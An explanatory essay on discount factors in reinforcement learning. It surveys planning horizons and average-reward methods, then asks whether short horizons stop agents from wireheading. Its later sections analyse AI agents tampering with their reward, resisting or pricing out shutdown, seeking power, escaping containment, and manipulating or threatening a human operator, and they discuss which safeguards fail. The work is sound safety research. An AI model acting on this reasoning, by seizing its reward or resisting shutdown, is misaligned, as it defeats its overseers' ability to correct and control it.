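Most problems of this size probably have a much lower threshold, but Allamigeon and colleagues also construct one whose threshold is extreme. Its rewards work like a lottery with nine stages. An agent can sit still and receive nothing, or take a reward of −1 to enter. It passes each stage with probability one tenth, and any failure sends it back to the start. If it passes all nine, it receives 1 at every step forever. Each entry has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, so entering is worthwhile only for an agent with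 an effective horizon of about a billion steps.

An agent with a horizon of a million steps never buys a ticket. The Blackwell-optimal agent keeps buying tickets, at an expected cost of about a billion, because it is sure to win eventually. Many designers would prefer the first agent, which suggests that people do not always want "long-run reward" in its strictest sense either.

The lottery depends on chance, and when each action has only one possible outcome, the threshold can't be as extreme in problems with many states. For rewards of a fixed size and n states, the logarithm of the horizon grows no faster than about √n × log n. In the hardest known examples, it grows as the cube root of n log n. Allamigeon and colleagues leave the gap between these two rates open.

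Any such bound requires a limit on how finely the rewards and probabilities can vary. If path B eventually gave a reward of 1.001 per step instead of 2, the threshold would rise from 0.933 to 0.9999, and a smaller advantage would push it even closer to 1.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that the threshold depends on how long actions take to affect reward, which nobody knows before exploring the environment. A learning agent that turns back after nine steps on path B has seen no sign that the path gives any reward. The designer could choose a very high γ to be safe, but most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

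### Why a short horizon can improve long-run results

An agent that has to learn its model of the world from limited data can earn more long-run reward by planning with a lower γ, even by the designer's own measure. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the designer's goal, from the planning discount factor, which the agent uses to work out a policy from its estimated model.

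One explanation for the benefit of a lower planning factor is that it protects against overfitting, or fitting accidents in the data. Suppose an agent has tried an action twice and reached a high-reward state once. It estimates the chance of reaching that state at 50 per cent, though the true chance may be 5 per cent. A far-sighted planner may take a long detour because of that estimate. A planner with a lower factor relies more on immediate rewards, so errors about where actions lead do less damage.

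Jiang and colleagues fix the rewards and count the policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, only one policy qualifies if there are no ties, because the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Raising γ can add policies to this set but never removes any.

If a policy is optimal in some world at one γ, then at any higher γ it is optimal in some world with the same rewards. The proof slows the first world down. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9, and the world is changed so that at each step the state stays the same with probability 10/11 and otherwise changes as before. Every policy's value at γ = 0.99 is then ten times its old value at γ = 0.9, so the same policy is still optimal. With ten states, two actions and a γ close enough to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are each optimal in some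 world with those rewards.

The size of this set, N, enters a bound on how much value the agent loses by planning with γ in an estimated model:

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest reward, γₑ is the evaluation factor, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The agent has n samples of each action in each state, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from planning with a shorter horizon than the designer's, and it falls to zero when γ reaches γₑ. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which shrinks with more data but grows quickly with γ. Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the factor 2R/(1−γ)² rises from 200R to 20,000R. Offsetting that increase requires 10,000 times as much data, even if N stays the same.

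Jiang and colleagues then generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and set the evaluation factor to 0.99. Each agent learned its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions. The best planning factor was often below 0.99, and it tended to rise with the amount of data. In a related test, raising the planning factor always improved the agent's results in its estimated model. In the real environment, raising it improved the results at first and then made them worse, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

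*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the pattern, but also tested the bound on problems of the same kind and found that it greatly overstates how much data an agent needs. According to the bound, an agent with fewer than 50,000 samples should plan with γ = 0, and one with more than 900,000 should use the full 0.99. In the simulations, intermediate values already worked best with five to 50 runs of ten steps. The bound correctly predicts that the best γ rises with the amount of data, but a designer can't use it to choose a value.

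The same team tried another remedy, keeping γ at 0.99 and having the planner assume that the agent would act at random with some probability at each step. The results were much like those for γ. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and less was needed as the data improved. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from keeping plans simple, not from wanting reward early. The two remedies aren't entirely separate, though, because random actions also make the later steps of a plan less reliable.

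The best planning horizon also depends on what else the agent knows. Khetarpal and colleagues studied agents that face a series of related tasks and carry over what they have learned about the world. As the agents gathered experience, their models improved and they could plan further ahead. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent chooses a separate horizon for each state according to how large its model's errors are near that state. It learned more efficiently than agents using the comparison methods.

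In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) measure the loss against the policy at the Blackwell threshold and examine which features of a problem make a short horizon safe. One is how much the agent's actions affect the next state. If they have no effect, a myopic agent loses nothing. A film recommender might come close to this if today's recommendation doesn't change what the viewer wants tomorrow. Lefebvre and Durand also find that short horizons can be especially useful when the agent sees only part of the state, as it does in most practical problems.

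All this work uses a short horizon because the agent's model is imperfect. A designer who adopts a short horizon for that reason should lengthen it as the model improves.

### Discounting as an objective in endless tasks

Naik and colleagues go further and claim that discounting isn't a proper objective for many of the most important tasks. These are continuing tasks, such as managing a warehouse or cooling a data centre, which never divide into separate episodes. They also assume function approximation, where the agent has too many states to list and must represent its policy with a limited set of parameters, for example in a neural network.

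Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy always exists when an agent can assign any action to any state, but with function approximation there may be no such policy. For example, a cleaning robot that can't tell two rooms apart has to turn the same way in both. Suppose turning left leads quickly to the charger only from the first room, and turning right only from the second. Neither policy is better in both rooms, so the definition doesn't rank one above the other.

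The designer could settle the matter by weighting the states and maximising a weighted average of their values. The average could include only the states in which the agent starts, but Naik and colleagues object to favouring these states because an agent that runs forever may never return to them. A more natural option is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it.

With that choice, however, discounting no longer affects the ranking of policies. If the current state is drawn from the policy's long-run distribution of visits, so is every later state. The expected reward at every future step is then the policy's average reward, r̄, and the expected discounted return is r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …), or r̄/(1−γ). Every policy's score is its average reward times the same constant, so all values of γ produce the same ranking. Richard Sutton (a co-author of Naik's paper) and Andrew Barto make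 this argument in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). They conclude that γ is a parameter of the algorithm and not part of the goal.

γ still affects what agents do. Common algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the discounted value of each action and pick the highest in the agent's current state, rather than maximising an average over all states. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after five steps, where the better option depends on γ. They acknowledge that for such algorithms γ "actually changes the problem being solved".

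The computing-device view is more convincing about what designers want than about what their agents do. A designer may choose γ = 0.9 purely for convenience, but the agent will still turn down a larger reward that comes too late.

The critique doesn't apply to episodic tasks, where the total reward in an episode already ranks all policies. In a continuing task, the designer may have good reason to care about particular starting states, as when a medical treatment begins with a diagnosis. Naik and colleagues accept that other weightings could be useful in some applications, but regard them as an extension of the standard problem. Their argument also assumes that the designer values reward equally whenever it arrives. Someone who prefers early reward, or whose γ represents a real chance of the run ending, has no reason to adopt the average-reward objective.

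### Average reward and its costs

Naik and colleagues recommend that designers maximise average reward directly. The agent then compares states by their differential value, which is the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the average reward from each one. Designers don't have to guess a suitable horizon, because the agent gives reward equal weight however far in the future it comes. Learning methods for average reward go back at least to 1993.

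Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, tested the approach on tasks with formal rules about endless behaviour, such as a requirement that an agent keep returning to a checkpoint. In the continuing setting, their method reliably found optimal policies, including in cases where earlier methods failed. In the episodic setting, its training time was competitive with that of the earlier methods.

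But the average reward doesn't depend on what happens in any finite period. An agent that wastes its first million steps and then takes path B has the same average reward as one that takes path B immediately. Blackwell optimality is stricter. Every Blackwell-optimal policy maximises average reward, but many other policies do too.

The average may also fail to exist. Hutter gives the example of a reward sequence with one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, each run twice as long as the last. The running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, whereas the discounted return is well defined at every step. He also proves a reassuring result for more settled cases. If the long-run average and the limit of the discounted value both exist, they are equal for any discount sequence with a finite sum and weights that never increase. (For this comparison, he divides the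 discounted return by the sum of its weights.)

Another difficulty is that a tiny change in a policy can greatly change its average reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls into a pit, where it earns nothing forever. Its average reward is 1 if it never falls, but 0 if it has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of falling at each step, because it is then certain to fall eventually. With γ = 0.99, the same risk lowers its discounted return only from 100 to about 99. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps in average reward can make gradient methods inefficient, since these methods improve a policy through small changes.

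They add that the average-reward version of the Bellman equation lacks the contraction property that makes value iteration reliable, and it can have more than one solution. Learning algorithms therefore need assumptions about the environment. Many require that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The robot's pit violates this assumption, as does much of ordinary life, and Hutter gives the example of losing an arm. Some of these assumptions are hard to check, even for someone who knows the environment completely.

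Grand-Clément and Petrik suggest going back to discounting. Solving the problem with any γ above the Blackwell threshold gives a policy that also maximises average reward. This works in every finite problem, without assumptions about which states the agent can reach. The drawback is again the size of the threshold.

### Learning with γ close to 1

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, keep the discount factor but remove one of the main obstacles to raising it. They treat average reward as the goal and γ as a parameter of the algorithm. Their example is a loop of three states, A, B and C, where the step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two steps give 0, so the average reward is 1 per step.

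| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Values of A, B and C minus 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

The three values in each row average 1/(1−γ), as the earlier argument about weighting states implies. This amount is common to all three states, so it doesn't help the agent choose between actions, but the agent still has to learn it. At γ = 0.99, the differences between the states' values are only about 2 per cent of the values themselves, so a small estimation error can hide them.

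The remedy is to keep a running estimate of the average reward and subtract it from every reward. The agent then learns the small numbers in the last column, which approach the differential values of 1, −1 and 0 as γ approaches 1. In the team's experiments with Q-learning, subtracting the average improved performance at commonly used discount factors, and the improvement grew as γ approached 1. It also made the agents insensitive to adding a constant c to every reward, which would otherwise shift all the values by c/(1−γ).

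Naik and colleagues suggest that a designer could change γ during an agent's life without forcing it to relearn everything, because the centred values hardly depend on γ. If the agent had a real time preference, this change would mean abandoning its earlier plans, as Hutter warned. But a designer who has wanted long-run reward all along would be correcting an approximation, and would have reason to lengthen the agent's horizon whenever better algorithms or more data made that practical.

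## The view that a short horizon keeps an agent from wireheading

Some safety researchers see a reason to keep an agent's horizon short even when algorithms could handle a longer one. If gaining control of the reward takes a long and demanding effort, an agent that gives little weight to the distant future has no reason to start.

### A conjecture about Bostrom's example

A commenter called Gram_Stone suggested a version of this idea in *[LINK] Wait But Why—The AI Revolution Part 2*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter, pinyaka, had asked why an AI that could modify itself would plan for reward over all time instead of just taking the strongest immediate reward. Gram_Stone replied that designers usually give such an AI the goal of maximising the "time-discounted integral" of its future reward. Gram_Stone guessed that they did this to make the AI care more about rewards from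 its handlers than about the far greater rewards it could get much later from wireheading, but immediately doubted the idea, adding, "My question looks wrong to me."

The phrase does go back to Bostrom, who used it in an example of a goal that fails. John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the goal as "Maximise the time-discounted integral of your future reward signal". Given this goal, the superintelligent AI in the example seizes its own reward circuit and fixes the signal at full strength. Danaher compares the AI to an addict and adds that the AI would take control of all available resources to keep its reward as high as possible.

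Bostrom therefore didn't treat discounting as a safeguard. But the example gives no discount rate, and "time-discounted" describes an agent with γ = 0.5 as well as one with γ = 0.9999. Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 12* (2014), suggest that a short time horizon should make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable than direct work on the task. The conjecture is more plausible for steep discounting than for discounting in general.

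### Why a late payoff may not justify the effort

The choice between honest work and wireheading has the same form as the earlier one between paths A and B. If honest work earns 1 per step, and seizing the reward channel takes d unpaid steps and then brings R per step forever, the seizure pays only if γᵈR is more than 1, which means that

d < ln R / ln(1/γ)

The case is strong because the preparation time an agent will accept grows only with the logarithm of R. At γ = 0.9, a tenfold increase in reward justifies at most 21 steps of preparation, and a millionfold increase at most 131. A designer can also limit R by capping the reward. If honest work already earns half the maximum, R can't exceed 2, and the same agent will spend at most 6 steps preparing a seizure.

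Some kinds of tampering take a long time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions that the video game *Super Mario World* lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. This takes a long series of precisely timed moves. If these took one minute, an agent that acted 60 times a second with γ = 0.99 would give the later reward a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the tampering would be worthwhile only if it multiplied reward by about 5 × 10¹⁵.

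A short horizon also limits what an agent has reason to do after it wireheads. Much of the danger in Bostrom's example comes from the AI's efforts to secure its reward for the distant future. At γ = 0.9, rewards beyond the next 100 steps make up less than 0.003 per cent of the value of a constant reward, so the agent would give up almost nothing to protect those later rewards.

The argument depends on wireheading being slow or requiring the agent to give up reward first. A short horizon does not stop an agent that can reach a reward switch in one step while giving up little reward.

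### Rewarding one action at a time

Leike and colleagues consider the extreme case, γ = 0. A myopic agent has no incentive to carry out a long-term plan or to accept a bad step now for a later benefit. They suggest it might therefore be less prone to several safety problems, such as disabling monitoring systems, escaping containment and creating other agents to help, because these could take several steps to pay off. They discuss reward tampering separately, but the same reasoning applies to any tampering that requires preparation.

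A myopic agent can still learn a long task if a trainer specifies it move by move, as Knox and Stone noted. Leike and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone developed, the agent learns to predict a trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. In COACH, the feedback indicates how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. With either method, a trainer could teach a backflip without being able to do one, but has to foresee which moves lead to it. MONA, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, divides the work between trainer and agent in a similar way.

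This makes safety depend on the trainer's judgement. Suppose an agent asks for administrator access to a computer, and the trainer rewards the request because it seems useful for the task. The agent needed no long-term plan to take that step, but it may now be one action away from the file that stores its reward. Leike and colleagues accept that the user becomes responsible for avoiding long-term harm, and that the method limits how well the agent can perform.

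### Planning only N steps ahead

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. At each step, the agent uses a learned model of its environment to work out the best policy for the next N steps, takes the first action of that policy, and then plans again from the new state. The real world continues indefinitely, but the world in the agent's plan ends after N steps, so rewards beyond that point don't affect its choice of action, however large they are.

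Holtman lists three safety benefits of limiting an agent's planning horizon to N steps. The agent never invests in new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps, which makes its actions easier for overseers to interpret. If the reward function gives the wrong value to events in the far future, the mistake has no immediate effect on safety. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

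A planning limit of N steps doesn't stop an agent from wireheading if it can do so within N steps. In Aslanides's demonstration, the agent with a six-step limit went straight to the self-modification tile once it was close enough. The limit also applies only to the steps that remain in a plan. Suppose N is 100 and gaining control of the reward takes 150 steps. If the first 60 are also useful for the agent's ordinary work, it will take them for that reason, and the other 90 will then fit within its limit. A designer who relies on a planning limit therefore has to make sure that ordinary work doesn't bring the agent within N steps of controlling its reward.

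### Ending the episode when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, limit the horizon with a physical barrier. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It works in episodes and maximises only the current episode's reward. The episode ends if the operator leaves the room.

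BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then, it has received all its reward for the episode, so power outside the room can't increase that reward. This argument doesn't require wireheading to be slow, and an episode can have as many steps as the task needs. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would continue with its task even if it knew exactly how to take over the world and seize control of its reward. An agent that maximised reward over its whole lifetime would have a reason to take over.

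The safety proof requires BoMAI to have the right beliefs about what determines its reward. BoMAI learns a model of the world from experience, and a false model could fit that experience well. For example, the model might wrongly imply that events BoMAI sets in motion outside the room can increase its reward. If BoMAI planned with this model, it could seek power outside the room.

To exclude such models, Cohen and colleagues give lower prior probability to models that need more computer memory. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model with this kind of mistake needs more memory than a true one, because it has to represent more of the world. Given this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually and permanently stops using dangerous models approaches 1 as the penalty on memory increases.

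The evidence for the assumption is limited. Cohen and colleagues found that, among agents with above-median scores on the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public ranking on standard learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory, but it doesn't test the particular false models that would make BoMAI dangerous.

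The proof also covers only the long run. Before then, Cohen and colleagues argue informally, BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The algorithm requires far too much computation to run, so they present it as a guide for designing practical systems.

The operator remains inside the room, and BoMAI has a reason to give them convincing answers whether or not the answers are correct. It could also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this unlikely to be very dangerous, because the operator could avoid the harm by doing nothing in the outside world. But deceiving or coercing the person who gives the reward still counts as wireheading under the broad definition. The design protects much better against attempts to gain power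 outside the room than against manipulation of the operator inside it.

### Horizons and resistance to shutdown

An agent that receives no reward after people switch it off may have a reason to stop them. To address this, Holtman also changes the agent's model. In one design, the agent plans with a model in which the stop button does nothing, so it has no direct incentive to block the button. An indirect incentive can remain. An agent built to make paperclips might plan to threaten people into helping, and it might block the button first to make the threat more effective.

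A short horizon might reduce resistance without any such change. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies how optimal agents behave across many reward functions, formed by rearranging a given set of rewards among an environment's states in every possible way. One action "tends" to be optimal compared with another if it does better in at least as many arrangements as it does worse.

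At γ = 0, only the reward in the next state matters to the agent. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, each next state is equally likely to be the best one, so the agent has no general tendency to choose the branch with more options.

Suppose an agent can either enter shutdown, a state it can never leave, or go to a junction, from which it must move to one of nine other states and stay there. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. Avoiding shutdown is optimal if the shutdown state's reward is less than a weighted average of the junction's reward, which has weight 1−γ and a mean of 0.5, and the best reward among the nine states, which has weight γ and a mean of 0.9. The probability of this is 0.5 + 0.4γ, which is 50 per cent at γ = 0, 70 per cent at 0.5, 86 per cent at 0.9, and close to 90 per cent as γ approaches 1. A shorter horizon weakens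 the tendency to avoid shutdown, but in this example only complete myopia (γ = 0) removes it.

Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to keep their options open at every γ, although at γ = 0 the tendency may be only a tie. The proof requires a strict symmetry, in which the possibilities after one action include a copy of all the possibilities after the other. Their results about shutdown apply more widely, but only to agents that maximise average reward, which they treat as the case γ = 1. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying at once leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions.

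Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others when γ is close to 1. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that they give no extended argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources. Their theorems also concern optimal policies in finite problems, and a trained agent may behave differently.

Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that agents with a low γ might accumulate short-term power, while those with a γ near 1 might accumulate long-term power. Power here means an agent's average ability to achieve many different goals from its current state. This is a problem for the view that a short horizon prevents wireheading, because immediate control over the reward could be useful even to a short-sighted agent.

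### How much an agent would pay to avoid shutdown

The theorems treat shutdown as a state that could have any reward. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) instead assumes that an agent gets no reward after shutdown, and calculates how much reward the agent would give up to remove the risk of being shut down. The agent earns 1 per step, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. It can use one step to make itself impossible to shut down, which reduces its total reward by C. It earns nothing in that step, but then receives 1 per step forever.

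If the agent accepts the risk, it has an expected return of 1/(1 − γ(1−p)). As in the survival reading of discounting, the chance of shutdown has the same effect as a lower discount factor. If the agent secures itself, its return is γ/(1−γ) − C. The most it would pay is the difference:

C* = γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−p))

With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk per step, C* is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps of reward to secure itself. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, it would give up as much as 3.74 steps. With γ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk, C* is −0.33, so the agent wouldn't secure itself even if C were zero.

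Both γ and the risk change between these examples. The same formula gives the following values of C* when only one of them changes:

| γ | 1% risk per step | 10% risk per step | 50% risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.98 | −0.82 | −0.33 |
| 0.9 | −0.17 | 3.74 | 7.18 |
| 0.99 | 48.75 | 89.83 | 97.02 |
| 0.999 | 908 | 989 | 997 |

If securing itself is free, the agent does it only when γ is above 1/(1+√p), where p is the risk. This threshold is about 0.91 for a 1 per cent risk and 0.59 for a 50 per cent risk. With a 1 per cent risk, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore removes the agent's incentive to secure itself, which strongly supports a short horizon within the model.

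The negative values, however, depend on the assumption that the agent earns nothing while it secures itself. If it could keep earning its normal reward during that step, every figure in the table would rise by 1 and all would be positive. The short horizon alone would then not deter the agent with γ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk, although a small penalty still would if it exceeded two thirds of a step's reward.

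Saklakov also assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the agent with γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success, even if it gave up no reward to make the attempt. The model keeps the risk of shutdown fixed as well, but people who noticed an agent preparing to resist would probably try to switch it off sooner.

Finally, the agent needs only one step to secure itself. If it first needed 20 steps of preparation without reward, the agent with γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk would no longer try, even if nobody could shut it down during those steps. Its return from securing itself would fall from 9 to about 1.1, below the 5.26 it expects from accepting the risk. The agent with γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk would still have a reason to try, because its return would fall only from 99 to about 81, still above the 50.25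 it expects from accepting the risk.

Wireheading would increase C*, because C* is proportional to the reward per step. If the agent with γ = 0.99 had increased its reward tenfold by seizing the reward channel, it would give up to the equivalent of the reward it used to get in 487 steps to avoid being switched off.

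## The view that discounting only changes when wireheading pays

A short horizon protects against wireheading only if gaining control of the reward takes time or requires giving up reward at the start. The best-known theoretical arguments that a capable agent will wirehead rely on neither condition, and they hold for almost any discount factor. On this view, γ affects how long an agent will prepare and which risks it will accept, but does not remove the incentive to wirehead.

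### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a device, the delusion box, that sits between an agent and its environment. All the agent's observations pass through the box, and the agent can program it to alter them. The reward is part of what the agent observes, so the agent can make the box report the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

The agent is based on AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that learns about an unknown environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It doesn't know at first whether there is a box. Suppose it gives the box a probability of P, and expects an average reward of r̄ per step in a world with a box that it leaves alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), since the agent can't get more than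 1 per step even if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, P has to exceed two thirds, and exploration can bring it as close to 1 as necessary.

The discount factor doesn't appear in this condition because the box takes effect in the same step as the agent's command. Both options therefore yield reward over the same steps, and the weights on those steps cancel. Ring and Orseau weight all rewards equally up to a fixed number of steps ahead, but they note that the argument also works for other computable weightings.

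They also describe an agent that can reach its goal only once and discounts with γ = ½. It still uses the box, even though its effective horizon is only two steps. Suppose reaching the real goal takes five steps, while a series of fake observations that satisfies the goal takes two. The real goal is worth (½)⁵ and the fake one P × (½)², so the agent prefers the fake if P is more than ⅛. With γ = 0.99, P would have to be more than 0.97. Steep discounting makes this agent more willing to cheat because cheating is quicker.

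Changing the agent's goal has more effect than changing its horizon. An agent that weights the future as the reward maximiser does, but tries to predict its observations, uses the box to feed itself a predictable stream. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't keep using the box, because it learns little from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally and don't present them as theorems. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

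*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) leaves out time. Its example is a chess player that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one modifies its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward. In the formal model, the agent takes one action and receives one reward, so there is no later reward to discount, and even a myopic agent would wirehead.

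A language model that grades its own work may be in a similar position, since it can inflate the grade in the same response as the answer. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* concerns models whose self-assigned grades determine their reward, and gives formal conditions under which an agent does strictly better by controlling the reward channel than by working on the task.

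All these arguments assume an agent that chooses actions for the reward it expects from them, which Turner disputes for trained agents.

### How much preparation an agent will accept

Outside such examples, tampering usually takes some preparation. As in the case for short horizons, wireheading that takes k unrewarded steps and then pays R per step forever is worthwhile if γᵏR is more than honest work earns per step. If honest work earns r, this means that

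k < ln(R/r) / ln(1/γ)

The figures below are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. They show the largest number of unrewarded steps for which an agent would still gain by wireheading:

| γ | R/r = 2 | R/r = 10 | R/r = 100 | R/r = 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 53 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 21 | 43 | 349 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 229 | 458 | 3,665 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 2,301 | 4,602 | 36,822 |

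An agent with ten times the effective horizon will accept roughly ten times as much preparation, whereas a tenfold increase in R adds only a fixed number of steps (229 at γ = 0.99). If wireheading needs no preparation (k = 0), an agent with any γ will wirehead whenever R is more than r.

The last column comes from Aslanides's demonstration, in which the self-modification tile replaces every reward with the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely represent, about 10¹⁶. Discounting is unlikely to explain why the agent ignored this tile until it came within six steps, the limit of its planner's search. Another experiment in the same thesis used γ = 0.99 with the same six-step limit. At that γ, walking up to 3,665 steps to the tile would be worthwhile if honest work gave a reward of 1 per step. Even at γ = 0.2, a walk of up to 22 steps would be worthwhile, and crossing an open ten-by-ten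 grid from corner to corner takes only 18.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended the software to four kinds of wireheading. On grids from 7 to 20 squares wide, special tiles let the agent replace its reward signal, the function that computes its reward, its observations, or the function that produces its observations. The agents sometimes missed the chance to wirehead because they had limited computing power, but they wireheaded consistently when the planner's horizon was set high enough. Limited search may therefore protect a weak agent from wireheading only until it becomes more capable, even if γ stays the same.

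The formula for k also assumes that the agent earns nothing while it prepares. If it can keep earning r, it loses nothing by preparing, so any R above r makes wireheading worthwhile at every γ above 0, however long the preparation takes. If preparing reduces the agent's usual reward by a tenth, an agent with γ = 0.9 will prepare for up to 22 steps to double its reward, compared with 6 if it earns nothing while preparing. An agent that can prepare alongside its ordinary work is therefore much harder to deter with a short horizon.

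The risk of failure helps the designer by reducing how long the agent will prepare to wirehead. If the attempt succeeds with probability q and failure leaves the agent with nothing, the expected reward is qR instead of R. At γ = 0.99, cutting the chance of success from 100 to 1 per cent reduces the longest acceptable preparation by 458 steps. For the 10¹⁶ reward, the limit falls to 3,207 steps.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards*, considers limiting R by making the agent care only about rewards of 0 and 1. The agent then has no use for an extremely large reward, but it may still wirehead to make the 1 more certain, unless the attempt is too dangerous. Like any cap on reward, this helps more when the agent already does well. If honest work earns the 1 in 99 per cent of steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 gains nothing from wireheading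 if it must give up even one step's reward to do it.

### When a longer horizon deters wireheading

A far-sighted agent has more to lose if people respond to wireheading by shutting it down. Suppose tampering pays R immediately, but operators notice and switch the agent off after m steps. The agent's return from wireheading is R(1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ), compared with r/(1 − γ) for honest work, so wireheading pays if

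γᵐ < 1 − r/R

With R = 2r and m = 10, wireheading gives the higher return if γ is below 0.933. An agent with γ = 0.9 gets 13.0r from wireheading and 10r from honest work, so it wireheads. An agent with γ = 0.99 would get 19.1r from wireheading and 100r from honest work, so it does not. The switching point is the same as for paths A and B, but here the more patient agent behaves as the designer wants.

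The deterrent weakens quickly as R rises. When γ is close to 1, the agent compares a return of roughly mR from wireheading with roughly r times its effective horizon from not wireheading. If R is 100r and shutdown still comes after ten steps, the agent refrains from wireheading only if its effective horizon is about a thousand steps or more. For the 10¹⁶ reward, the effective horizon would have to be about 10¹⁷ steps.

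If wireheading requires preparation and leads to shutdown, agents with medium horizons are the most likely to do it. Suppose preparation takes ten unrewarded steps, and the agent then gets 10r per step for 20 steps before operators shut it down.

| γ | Return from honest work | Return from wireheading | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2r | 0.02r | honest work |
| 0.9 | 10r | 30.6r | wireheading |
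| 0.99 | 100r | 164.7r | wireheading |
| 0.999 | 1,000r | 196.1r | honest work |

The agent's choice changes at a γ of about 0.795 and again at about 0.994, which is the Blackwell threshold for this example. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 would make the agent wirehead, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 would stop it from doing so. Whether more discounting makes wireheading less likely therefore depends on when the gains and losses arrive.

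This deterrent also depends on the agent expecting people to notice the wireheading and be able to shut the agent down. An agent that could wirehead secretly or prevent the shutdown would have much less reason to refrain.

### What a wireheaded agent does next

Some people expect wireheading to be a fairly harmless failure. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post intended to give a fair hearing to arguments against catastrophic risk from AI, presents their argument that an AI that could kill all humans in pursuit of its goal would find it easier to do something like bribe a human to change its source code. Steep discounting would strengthen this argument because it favours the quicker route.

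The opposing argument starts from the agent's position after it has succeeded in wireheading. Its reward is then as high as it can be, so its return depends mainly on keeping that reward. People might switch the agent off or restore the original reward, so it has a reason to stop them, and the surest way might be to take control of everything that could interfere.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, illustrate this with another chess player. It discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it send a command instead of a move, and it uses the bug to make its utility function return 1 whatever happens. It then only needs to make sure nobody changes the function back. They write that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving and could be hard to stop.

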